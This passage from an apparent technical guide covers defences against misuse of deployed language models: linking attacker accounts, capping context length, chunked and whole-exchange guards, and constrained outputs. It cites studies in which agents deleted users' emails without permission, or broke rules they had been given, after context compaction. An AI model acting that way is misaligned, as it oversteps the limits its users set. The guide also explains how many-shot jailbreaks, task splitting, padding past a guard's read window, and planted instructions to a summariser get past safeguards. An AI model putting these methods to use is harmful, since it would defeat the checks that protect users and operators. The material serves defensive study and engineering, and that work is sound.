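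Even with perfect information about what every request provides, the defence in the last row of the table has to block more than a fifth of the matched benign requests to stop the attacks. If it keeps a separate list for each linkable group, it blocks no requests and the attacks succeed, because the attacker uses a new identity for every request. Several of the realistic defences were also good at recognising which requests provided a protected capability, but they blocked the attacker's request about as often as a student's.

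In a separate check, two defences held the average success rate to 8.75% and zero within the caps when the attacker had one attempt. With one retry, both rates rose to almost 99%.

### How much depends on the set-up

Sun and colleagues kept only tasks in which every piece had at least ten benign alternatives, and these are the hardest cases to defend against. If a harmful task needs one answer that almost nobody else wants, *d* is close to zero and the defender can withhold that answer. The theorem therefore applies fully to tasks made entirely of common questions, like the robot task, and much less to tasks with a rare step. Nobody has published data on how common each type is among the harms that providers worry about most.

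The traffic is also artificial, and Sun and colleagues don't claim to know how many real users ask for the same capabilities or how often they return. With only one benign request for each of the attacker's, the running summary limited attack success on new families to 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% by the fifth.

Some of the tested monitors had limitations that a deployed monitor could avoid. The four judges were small models with 2 billion parameters that read only the first 400 characters of a request. Nearly all the matched benign requests opened with a longer passage of background, so the judges never reached the question. *TwinGate* read 64 tokens, or about 4% of a typical request. Sun and colleagues removed the shared opening and found that the monitors' scores no longer separated the original attack requests from the benign ones, so better reading would not have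 revealed the attacker. The table is still weak evidence about how a well-built monitor would perform, but the theorems and the exact list don't depend on these judges.

An operator could also reject the 1% cap. In one of the simulated streams, matched requests made up only 0.061% of the benign traffic. Blocking a quarter of them would affect about one benign request in 6,500, which many companies would accept to stop a serious attack. Sun and colleagues object that this average understates the burden on users, because it falls on a small group of people with a legitimate need. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm the defence prevents and on whether those people can get the answer some other way.

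The experiment assumes that accounts can never be linked, which favours the attacker more than any of its other assumptions. A new identity is free and a blocked attempt has no consequences, whereas a shared credit card or network address can link real accounts.

### Monitors that succeeded across accounts

The online stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built caught most attacks spread over many accounts. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, but the monitor had an easier task. It had to notice a cluster of unusual activity rather than decide which of thirteen identical questions came from the robot builder. The harmless traffic included no innocent users asking for the same steps as the attacker, and the parts of each attack resembled one another because they all came from one hacking exercise.

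Sun and colleagues also tolerated fewer false blocks than that monitor produced. Their table includes a clustering defence modelled on Brown and colleagues' monitor. It scored zero, but it cannot read what the agents do, so the score is not a fair test of the original. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the subtasks can still hide the evidence.

Monitors that follow one conversation or one account succeed because they already have all the pieces together. Sun and colleagues include a defender that knows which answers the attacker will combine. By withholding only the last piece, it stops every attack without blocking any benign requests. Better linking of accounts can therefore help a service far more than a better classifier, at least against attacks made of common questions.

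### A network of 24,000 accounts

The best documented case of account networks is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its models' abilities by training their own models on Claude's answers. According to the report, they collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account over the whole campaign, so the average account would never have reached a cap of 1,000 requests a day.

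Much of this traffic came through resellers. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Accounts in such a network don't correspond to individual customers, because each customer's requests are spread across many accounts and each account may carry requests from many customers.

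Anthropic still connected the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to individual researchers. Moonshot's accounts were harder to recognise as one operation because they were of several types. The accounts therefore did not meet Sun and colleagues' definition of unlinkable. But each company had between 150,000 and 13 million exchanges with the model, often using repetitive prompts. A robot builder who sends five questions through five rented accounts would leave far less to compare.

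Access to such networks is easy to buy. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes an open trade that serves students, hobbyists and software companies as well as AI laboratories, often at a tenth of the official price. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who says that six of its about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar models. Qian argues that the methods used in this trade could serve a terrorist as well as a programmer, and that suppliers can replace a banned account within hours.

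### Phone numbers, payments, deposits and delays

A service can make each new identity more expensive, even though it can't observe who combines the answers. In the second test with dense traffic, when the attacker could make up to five attempts at each piece, attacks took an average of 3.5 to 5.4 requests, depending on the defence, and each request came from a new identity. The cost of five identities is therefore a reasonable measure of what a split-up task costs the attacker.

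Phone verification adds almost nothing to the cost of opening many accounts. The Jerusalem Post reports on a study in *Science* that collected a year of prices from four services that rent out phone numbers for receiving verification codes. A number typically cost less than 30 US cents, so five would typically cost less than $1.50. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* announced an index of more than 500 platforms, where an operator can look up the going rate for its own type of service. Phone checks still shut out people who have no phone of their own.

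Requiring payment can link accounts that share a card, but it excludes people without a card that the provider accepts. Attackers can get around the requirement by buying stolen cards or using a reseller that takes local payment. Qian also reports that resellers register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 free credit. A phone number costs 30 cents, so each new account earns the attacker more than it costs. An operator worried about account networks should therefore withhold free credit until an account has some proof beyond a phone number.

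A refundable deposit is a stronger version of the same idea. If the workshop application asked for $20, five accounts would tie up $100 and 24,000 would tie up $480,000. This would hamper a large network much more than the robot builder, but $20 is also a serious obstacle for a student in a poor country. The deposit would deter more if users lost it for misuse, but if the monitor can't tell the robot builder from a student, students would sometimes lose their money too.

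A waiting period costs no money, but it hurts anyone with an urgent one-off need, such as a student with an exam the next day. It also delays an attacker only once, however many accounts they open together. If new accounts must wait 30 days before asking certain questions, the robot builder can open five on the same day. A delay tied to a scarce document works better. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), OpenAI lets one identity document verify only one developer organisation every 90 days. Somebody with a single document would need 360 days to verify five organisations, although five people's documents would remove the wait.

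### Identity documents

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a spokesperson later described the ID requirement as a route of appeal for a small number of flagged accounts. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says requests can also appear when users open certain features or during routine checks.

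The company accepts only original physical documents and refuses digital driving licences, student cards, scans and temporary paper IDs. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes people with valid Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who say they lost their accounts after the check. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

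The check raises an attacker's cost from cents to tens or hundreds of dollars. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, cites a Hong Kong outlet that found Claude accounts in the names of Indonesians on sale for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350), depending on the subscription. The sellers did not guarantee that an account would keep working. These are asking prices and include the subscription, so the identity alone may cost less. Antipov also relays an unconfirmed story about a dealer who rode 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle to pay villagers for the use of their faces.

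At $50 each, five accounts cost $250, which would put off a curious teenager but not a determined criminal. The added cost is much greater for attacks that use up accounts. In the earlier example of an attempt budget of ten flags, an automated search against a dedicated guard needed 33,000 accounts, which would cost at most $9,900 in phone numbers but about $1.65 million at the lowest Indonesian price. Identity checks and attempt budgets therefore strengthen each other against jailbreak searches, but a split-up task that triggers no flags remains affordable.

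Selective checks also miss people. Qian says she can still use Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore without triggering one.

### Vetted access for sensitive work

A provider can restrict certain capabilities to people who have shown why they need them, instead of checking everybody. OpenAI does this for security work that could help attackers as well as defenders. It asks businesses and security practitioners for additional identification and a description of their professional use (*Request Daybreak Access*). The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

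Individual members must pass a government ID check. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login key that stays inside a physical device (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). Members without one return to standard access. The passkey makes a vetted account harder to steal, which matters because some of the hackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using compromised business accounts.

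Vetting makes Sun and colleagues' problem easier for the defender, because the legitimate users of a sensitive capability become a recognisable, returning group, as in the first column of the retry table. The service can then refuse everyone else every time, so retries from new accounts gain nothing. This also shuts out people who have a legitimate need but can't prove it, such as students, hobbyists and independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them. To get access, an attacker has to invent a professional history, recruit an insider or take over a vetted user's account. None of these methods has a published price. OpenAI does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

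Vetting works only for capabilities that few people need. It would be absurd to ask an engineering student to document a professional reason for a question about motor torque, so vetting can't stop a task made entirely of such questions.

### Credentials that don't reveal a name

Sun and colleagues also list privacy-preserving credentials among the possible remedies, without developing the idea. In one common design, an issuer checks once that someone is a real and distinct person, then gives them a cryptographic credential. The holder can use it to prove to the workshop application that they have a valid credential and no other account there, without revealing who they are. The application gets a stable pseudonym for applying rate limits and attempt budgets and for keeping a history of requests, and it doesn't have to store identity documents.

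Such a system shuts out people whom the issuer can't or won't check, and people who refuse to be checked. An attacker needs one willing or deceived person per identity. The only evidence here of what an identity costs comes from Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to prove that they are distinct. Qian reports that dealers sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each. The people scanned may be harmed later, since dealers can resell their biometric data for other kinds of fraud.

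Even a credential that nobody could sell would leave two gaps. Five friends can each ask one question under their own identities and pool the answers. One person can also ask OpenAI about batteries, Anthropic about motors and Google about sensors, and no company can connect the three questions unless the companies share their users' records.

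## Limiting context length and checking everything the model reads

A length cap defends against long-context smuggling, in which the attacker needs space either to weaken the model's refusals or to hide something from a guard. The cap applies to each request separately, so it works equally well whether or not the service can link the sender's accounts. Its usefulness depends on how much space those attacks need and whether honest users need more.

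### Learning from examples in the input

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its input without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt for the workshop application contains ten customer messages, each followed by a part number, the model will probably answer an eleventh message with a part number. A many-shot jailbreak exploits in-context learning by filling the input with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adding the attacker's real question at the end.

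The attack became practical when the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens in early 2023 to a million in early 2024. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of its research, reports that models still refused after a handful of dialogues but often answered after a very large number. The tests used up to 256 dialogues. The attack often needed fewer dialogues when the model was larger or when it was combined with another jailbreak method.

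The full paper, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, reports that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law. If *P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after *n* examples, then roughly

−log *P* = *Cn*<sup>−α</sup>,

where *C* and α are constants that depend on the model and the kind of question. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that the jailbreak is ordinary in-context learning with bad examples.

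A cap on context length can greatly reduce the risk, although the curve has no threshold below which the attack is impossible. Suppose α is 0.5 and a harmful answer has a probability of 13.5% after 256 examples, which makes −log *P* equal to 2. A cap that leaves room for only 16 examples raises −log *P* to 8 and lowers the probability to 0.03%.

Anthropic also trained a model to refuse inputs that looked like many-shot jailbreaks, but the harmful answers came back once the input contained more examples. In the formula, training that doubled *C* and left α at 0.5 would force the attacker to use four times as many examples. An attacker with a million tokens to fill can still do that, but a length cap well below the new number could stop them. Training and length caps therefore work better together than either does alone.

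Another defence classified and modified the prompt before the model received it. In one case it cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, a much better result than the training achieved. However, that figure covers a single attack, and Anthropic was still studying how the changes affected its models' usefulness. The company called a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but said it preferred a solution that let users keep long inputs.

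### Length without harmful examples

If many-shot attacks worked only through harmful examples, a guard could look for those and ignore length. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on open Llama and Qwen models by filling inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text, then asking one of 50 clearly harmful questions.

Input length mattered more than content. Success tracked the length of the input whether 128, 512 or 2,048 examples filled the window. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. Repeating one example hundreds of times also worked, as did meaningless placeholder text. A length cap would reject a long input of harmless or placeholder text, but a guard that searches for harmful examples would find none in it.

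These results don't fit the in-context learning explanation well, and neither does the way success varied with input length. Success peaked when the input was 512 to 1,024 tokens long, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. With ordinary prose as the filler, the early peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. A cap on input length can prevent the late rise, but hardly any application could set one low enough to prevent the early peak.

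Most of these experiments also included an instruction designed to weaken the model's refusals. When a harmless instruction was used instead, the models largely resisted until the input approached its maximum length. Long inputs therefore seem more effective at strengthening other jailbreaks than as a jailbreak on their own, at least on these models.

Another test may explain part of the disagreement with Anil and colleagues. Before instruction training, a small Llama model behaved as in-context learning predicts: harmful examples weakened it and harmless ones had little effect. After training, it was more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. Developers may have trained models against the obvious form of the attack without fixing their weakness to long contexts.

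### How newer models fare

Newer models almost always refuse a harmful request stated openly, even in a long input. Fu and colleagues tested 15 models with 100 harmful requests, which they either wrote out in full or divided into two to four incomplete pieces. They placed these in up to 64,000 tokens of text from old books and asked the model to describe the procedure that the inserted facts implied. The table shows the percentage of answers that did not fully carry out the harmful request. The figures for divided requests are averages over three ways of dividing them.

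| Model | Stated openly, no filler | Stated openly, 64,000 tokens | In pieces, no filler | In pieces, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 96 | 35 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Average of all 15 | 100 | 95 | 55 | 42 |

A strict cap on context length would help an application built on gpt-oss-120b, whose safe answers fell from 91% to 40% as the filler grew. It would do little for one built on Gemini 3 Pro, which carried out about two thirds of the divided requests even without filler. On average, dividing the request causes most of the loss of safety, and a divided request is short enough to fit under any cap.

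When Fu and colleagues divided harmless requests in the same way, the small model gpt-oss-20b worked out the hidden request 95% to 100% of the time, so the models were not simply confused by the pieces. At 64,000 tokens, the larger gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers 12% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 63% at the highest. An operator who needs long inputs could therefore use a higher setting for them, although each answer would require more computation and more than a third of the attacks would still succeed.

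All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced several of them. The results in the table vary so much that an operator should test its own model in the same way rather than rely on the average.

### Choosing a cap from real inputs

Operators should first measure how long legitimate inputs are. The count should cover everything the model will read, including the application's instructions, the conversation so far, attached files, search results and tool outputs. Operators should count tokens rather than characters, because the same sentence can take far more tokens in some languages than in English, and a cap based on English text would then refuse people writing in those languages more often.

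Logs can be misleading if the application already has a cap, because people with longer documents may have given up and gone elsewhere, so their inputs are missing. Small samples also contain little information about the longest inputs, since only one request in a log of 1,000 lies above the 99.9th percentile.

Suppose the workshop application logs 10,000 legitimate requests, of which 9,000 are ordinary questions and 1,000 ask about an uploaded manual. The next table compares four possible caps. The last three columns estimate how many examples a many-shot jailbreak could fit under each cap, based on the approximate example lengths in Kim and colleagues' three main collections. These estimates ignore the space that the application's instructions take up.

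| Cap in tokens | Questions refused, of 9,000 | Manual requests refused, of 1,000 | Examples of 64 tokens | Examples of 250 tokens | Examples of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 450 | 990 | 31 | 8 | 2 |
| 8,000 | 9 | 700 | 125 | 32 | 8 |
| 32,000 | 0 | 200 | 500 | 128 | 32 |
| 128,000 | 0 | 20 | 2,000 | 512 | 128 |

A single cap of 8,000 tokens would block 709 requests, nearly all of them about manuals. Capping questions at 8,000 tokens and manuals at 128,000 would block only 29. Setting caps by task therefore avoids most refusals, but an attacker can get the higher cap by presenting a malicious document as a manual. Requests under that cap need stricter safeguards, or the operator can reserve it for customers it knows.

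Even the 8,000-token cap leaves room for 125 short examples. Lowering the cap until only 31 fit would mean refusing one question in twenty. There is no published figure for how many examples are safe, since the number depends on the model, the wording and any other jailbreak the attacker adds. An operator can estimate it by running a many-shot test on its own model at each cap it is considering.

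### Limiting turns as well as tokens

A long conversation can weaken a model's refusals even if each message is short. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes tests in which an automated user kept pressing for something the model had refused. Safety began to fall around the third or fourth turn and was down to about 45% by the eleventh. Earlier concessions stay in the context and may influence later answers, although the experiment does not show that they are the only cause.

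A cap of three turns would stop most of that decline but make a chat service nearly useless. A cap of 30 would suit students but give a persistent attacker plenty of time. An operator could use its own logs to choose a number in between, as with tokens, or run a stricter guard after ten turns. Reaching the cap forces an attacker to restart the persuasion, but it also makes a student explain the project again.

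Turn caps and token caps cover different attacks. A many-shot jailbreak can put hundreds of invented turns inside a single message, which a turn counter counts as one. Turn caps also work poorly for agents. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used logs from research agents that averaged 310 turns, only one of them from the user. A cap on user turns would never affect such an agent, while a cap on all turns would stop it in the middle of ordinary work.

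### Rejecting or cutting text that doesn't fit

The simplest way to handle an input that exceeds the cap is to reject it and tell the user the limit, so the user knows that the application hasn't read the document. But many people will then split the document and send it in parts, which produces the same traffic pattern as a decomposition attack.

Cutting the input keeps the conversation going but can produce a misleading answer. If a student uploads a 300-page manual and asks for every safety warning, an application that silently drops the last hundred pages will return a list that looks complete but omits any warnings on those pages. An application should therefore notify the user when it cuts text.

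The choice of what to cut also affects security. Many programs drop the oldest text first, which often includes the application's own instructions. If the workshop application stores its ban on wheeled robots as the first message of the conversation, the robot builder can push the ban out by pasting in enough harmless text. Rules the user gave early on disappear in the same way. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns of conversations of about 100,000 tokens, none of the rules they had placed in the first message survived.

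The application should therefore store its instructions separately, reserve space for them, and reinsert them after every cut. It should also cut the text before the guard runs, so the guard checks the same text the model will read.

### What a summary loses and what it keeps

Many agents now replace old text with a summary when their context fills up, a process developers call compaction. The summary usually keeps the goal and the progress so far, but often leaves out restrictions on how to do the work.

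Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user agreed. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the next message cut the number to 13. Across a wider set of tests, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. A separate program that extracted the instructions and attached them to each summary preserved more than 90%.

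Compaction can lead a model to break a rule, depending on where the rule is stored. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models tasks that would break a rule stated earlier in the session. None broke it while the full text was in the context, but after compaction they did so in 30% of runs. In a follow-up with three models, compaction caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's standing instruction, 45 when it came from the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output.

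The losses were mainly among rules specific to one organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. Violations of these rules rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for rules against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. A ban on wheeled robots would also be fragile, because no model is trained to refuse requests involving them. Chen prevented every violation in the main test by adding the rules again after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens.

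An attacker can also cause this loss deliberately. A file or web page that an agent reads can contain an instruction to the summariser to leave out a rule. One model completely resisted a fixed version of this attack, but broke the rule in 65% of runs after Chen optimised the wording. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the instructions for writing a summary, which usually don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. A planted sentence can therefore end up in the summary next to the user's real instructions.

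Harmful influence can survive in a summary that looks clean. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 pairs of online discussions, identical except that one participant was hostile in one version and constructive in the other. Every summary of these discussions passed a standard toxicity check. Later participants who read summaries of the hostile versions still wrote replies that averaged 0.141 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 for the constructive versions.

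Rewriting the finished summaries left more than half of that gap, while removing hostile messages before the summariser read them closed it almost completely. The experiment measured rudeness in simulated discussions, so it doesn't prove that dangerous instructions would survive summarisation in the same way, but it gives an operator a good reason to run the guard on the original text as well as on the summary.

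### Moving to a fresh context

The most thorough way to handle old text is to discard all of it and restart with the application's instructions and the latest request. This removes the examples of a many-shot jailbreak, the concessions from a long argument and any filler. This method fails if the agent has a memory that lasts between sessions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests such agents, focusing on cases in which an agent saves an instruction from a web page as a rule and applies it in a later session, after the page itself is gone.

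A fresh context also helps anyone who splits up a task. The robot builder's questions about batteries, motors and sensors are perhaps 30 tokens each, so they would pass even the 2,000-token cap. If the application starts a new context for every question, no context contains more than one of them. A length cap can't prevent this at any setting, because shorter contexts make the attack easier.

An operator can avoid part of this conflict by giving the model a short context and storing the full history in the application, where a monitor can evaluate requests together.

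### What users of long inputs lose

People who analyse documents lose the most from a cap on context length, because some questions depend on the whole text. A lawyer who wants to know whether clause 4 of a contract contradicts clause 90 can't get the answer from a program that reads ten clauses at a time. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a GPT-5 agent that summarised as it read. It scored 70.5 on a web research test but only 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input.

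Coding agents lose less from a context limit, because their work stays on disk and they can read the files again. Salle and colleagues made agents summarise their context whenever it reached a set limit, which ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, the limit made no measurable difference to performance on three long tests of coding and research. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored about 0.60 on one of the tests with limits of 260,000 tokens or more, but 0.38 with a limit of 160,000. The samples were small, with two runs per task and a few tasks from each test.

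Summaries can also drop instructions, which the test scores don't show. One of the tests gave the agents three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one rule and the tenth dropped about two. The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. A long-running agent may therefore finish the job but damage something its user had told it not to touch.

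A limit of 160,000 tokens gives little protection, because Kim and colleagues' attacks needed at most 128,000 tokens and those of Fu and colleagues at most 64,000. A cap high enough to leave coding agents' performance unchanged also allows every long-context attack described so far, so the agents' safety has to come mainly from checking what they read.

### When a guard reads less than the model

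A guard can't detect harmful text that it doesn't read. If the model accepts 100,000 tokens and the guard reads only the first 8,000, an attacker can get past the guard by putting the harmful part later. The judges in Sun and colleagues' experiment had this weakness because they read only the first 400 characters. Text can also go unchecked when an application screens the user's message and then adds search results, files or tool output without screening them.

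The guard must receive all text that reaches the model, and the length cap should not exceed the length at which the operator has tested the guard. Most guards get much worse as the input grows, so a guard may accept a long input without checking it reliably.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how detection declined as text grew longer in 15 configurations of widely used guards. They placed short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. Average detection fell from 76% to 25%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard held up best, falling from 84% to 69%, while two other guards detected almost nothing at the longest setting. When the filler was computer code, average detection for six guards fell from 84% to 49%.

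To find the cause of the decline, the researchers also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the decline comes from dilution by harmless text rather than from length itself. Measurements inside six guards support this conclusion. The share of the guard's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the input) that went to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew.

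Some guards also failed to return a readable verdict. On a set of many-shot jailbreaks, the examples in the input disrupted one guard so badly that 88% of its outputs were unreadable. An application that treats an unreadable verdict as permission would let all of those inputs through. It should instead hold the request or send it to another guard.

### Reading in chunks or all at once

A simple remedy for dilution is to cut the input into chunks and run the guard on each. If the guard flags any chunk, the application blocks the whole input. Chen and colleagues used chunks of 64 to 512 words, depending on the guard and the length of the input. For six guards, average detection of many-shot jailbreaks rose from 74% to 100%. Detection of another attack, which buries a harmful instruction in harmless text, rose from 65% to 81%. The guards that already worked well on long inputs gained little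 or nothing.

Their chunks did not overlap, so a boundary could fall in the middle of a harmful passage. If chunks of 512 words overlap, with each starting 256 words after the previous one, any passage of up to 256 words appears whole in at least one chunk. The guard then has to read nearly everything twice, so an input of 100,000 words needs 390 chunks instead of 196.

Reading more chunks also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will block 18% of harmless 100,000-word documents if it reads each one in 196 chunks, and 32% if it reads each in 390. An operator should set the threshold by measuring false alarms on whole documents of realistic length. The operator could also send a flagged chunk and the text around it to a more capable guard instead of blocking the document at once.

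Checking a long input in chunks does not catch a request whose pieces are on pages 40, 300 and 900, because no chunk contains more than one piece. A guard that reads the whole input has all the pieces, but it must find them among a lot of unrelated text, connect them and recognise the result as harmful. Fu and colleagues found that even large models often connect the pieces but fail to recognise the result as harmful. Using both kinds of guard covers more attacks than using either alone, though a well-scattered request may still get past both.

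### Reading the request and the answer together

Scattered harmful content is often easier to catch in the model's answer than in the input. The model has to put the pieces together to use them, so its answer contains the harmful material in one place. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of misuse a reconstruction attack. In their example, the attacker hides parts of a question throughout a large body of code and asks the model to reassemble the question and give a disguised answer.

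Cunningham and colleagues' system, Constitutional Classifiers++, relies on the single guard for whole exchanges described earlier, which they call an exchange classifier. The guard checks the request first, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, reading each batch together with the request. The reassembled text often resembles a cipher, which the guard is already trained to recognise, and a disguise is easier to detect when the guard has also read the instructions for it.

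The table compares the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. As before, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing, compared with separate guards | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
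| One guard for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small guard first, larger guard for what it flags | 28% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe first, then guard and probe together | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The paper reports 2.2 times fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt with a single exchange guard than with separate guards, although the rates in its table work out to 2.1. Either figure is uncertain because the testers found only 13 vulnerabilities with the separate guards and 2 with the exchange guard. If both systems had been equally strong, there would still have been about a one in four chance of finding two or fewer in the number of queries made against the exchange guard. The two systems also protected different models. The explanation for why the exchange guard should work better is still convincing.

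The savings in computing are much clearer. In the third system, a small guard reads every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger one. A high rate of false alarms is acceptable because the small guard refuses nothing itself. Part of the saving came from newer, more efficient guard models rather than from the two-stage design.

The fourth system begins with a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from numbers the protected model already produces while it writes, so it takes almost no extra computing. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate guard, and the system then combined the probe's score with the guard's. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

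Anthropic ran this version on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month starting in December 2025, recording its decisions without enforcing them. It would have refused 0.05% of exchanges. In about 198,000 test attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the main programme did find general jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

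These guards look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An operator concerned about fraud or hacking would need different training data and might get more false alarms, since ordinary work resembles those harms more closely. Cunningham and colleagues also give no detection rates by input length. They cut every conversation to 20,000 tokens when comparing probes and guards on recorded jailbreaks, so the results provide little evidence about detecting an attack hidden in a million tokens.

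A company that uses another company's model through an API usually can't run a probe, because the provider doesn't share the model's internal activations. It can still build the two-stage version from a small guard and a larger one, if both receive the request and the answer. For very long inputs, it could check the request in chunks before the model reads it, then give the exchange guard the answer, the user's instructions and any chunks that looked suspicious. Nobody has published a test of that combination, and it could miss a disguised answer if the instructions for the disguise were in a chunk that looked harmless.

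## Restricting and validating the structure of outputs

A guard has to detect harmful text before it can block it. An application that needs only a few short values from the model can avoid much of this detection by making long answers impossible. If the workshop application's order desk can return only a category, an order number and a status, nobody can get a page of instructions from a single answer, however well they disguise the request.

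### Asking, constraining and checking

Developers often say "structured output" without making clear whether anything enforces the structure. Many applications only ask for it in the prompt, for instance by telling the model to answer in JSON, a common text format for named fields and their values. The model usually complies, but nothing forces it to, and a user who can persuade it to ignore its other instructions can also persuade it to ignore this one.

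Compliance also falls as schemas become more complicated. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on thousands of schemas from real software. Given only a prompt and two examples, the model returned valid answers for 90% of the schemas for simple function calls but only 13% of the hardest ones from public code repositories. Today's models are much better at this. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested can produce valid JSON.

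Constrained decoding enforces the format while the model writes. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Constrained decoding changes each step as follows:

1. A checker works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, given the text so far.
2. A mask sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks the next token from them.

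If *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability is

*p*<sub>C</sub>(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z* for a permitted token, and 0 for any other,

where *Z* is the total probability that the model originally gave to permitted tokens. Suppose the order desk has reached its status field, and the model gives 50% to "shipped", 20% to "open", 20% to "probably" and 10% to "sorry". The schema permits only the first two, so *Z* is 0.7. After masking, "shipped" has a probability of 71% and "open" has 29%.

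A jailbreak can change the model's probabilities but not the mask. Even a fully jailbroken model can't begin a robot plan in the status field, because the mask sets the probability of every token that would start one to zero. However, the mask doesn't affect which permitted value the model picks.

After the model has finished, an ordinary program validates its answer. This works with any model, and the program can look things up in a database. Applications that use constrained decoding still need validation, because the software that builds the masks has bugs. Geng and colleagues ran four such programs on the official tests for JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON data. XGrammar permitted at least one invalid answer in 38 of the 45 test categories, and Guidance did so in one.

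### Validating an answer from the order desk

The order desk reads a customer's message and fills in three fields. The category must be delivery, fault, refund or other. The order number must have eight digits or be "none". The status must be open, shipped, delivered or unknown.

The values "other", "none" and "unknown" give the model a way to decline. If the schema accepted only eight-digit numbers, the mask would force the model to invent one when a customer hadn't mentioned an order.

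When an answer arrives, the application processes it in four stages:

1. It parses the text as JSON. If this fails, for example because the answer stops halfway, the application goes straight to the last stage.
2. It checks that the answer has exactly these three fields, with permitted types and values. It must reject extra fields, because an unexpected field called "notes" could contain anything.
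3. It checks the meaning against business rules. The order must exist and belong to the customer who is logged in, and the status must match the company's records.
4. It releases the answer, asks the model to try again, or refuses and passes the customer to a person.

A retry is reasonable when the JSON is malformed, but the application should cap the number of retries. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) points out that retrying after a parsing error does nothing for answers that are well formed but wrong. Only the third stage has a chance of catching those.

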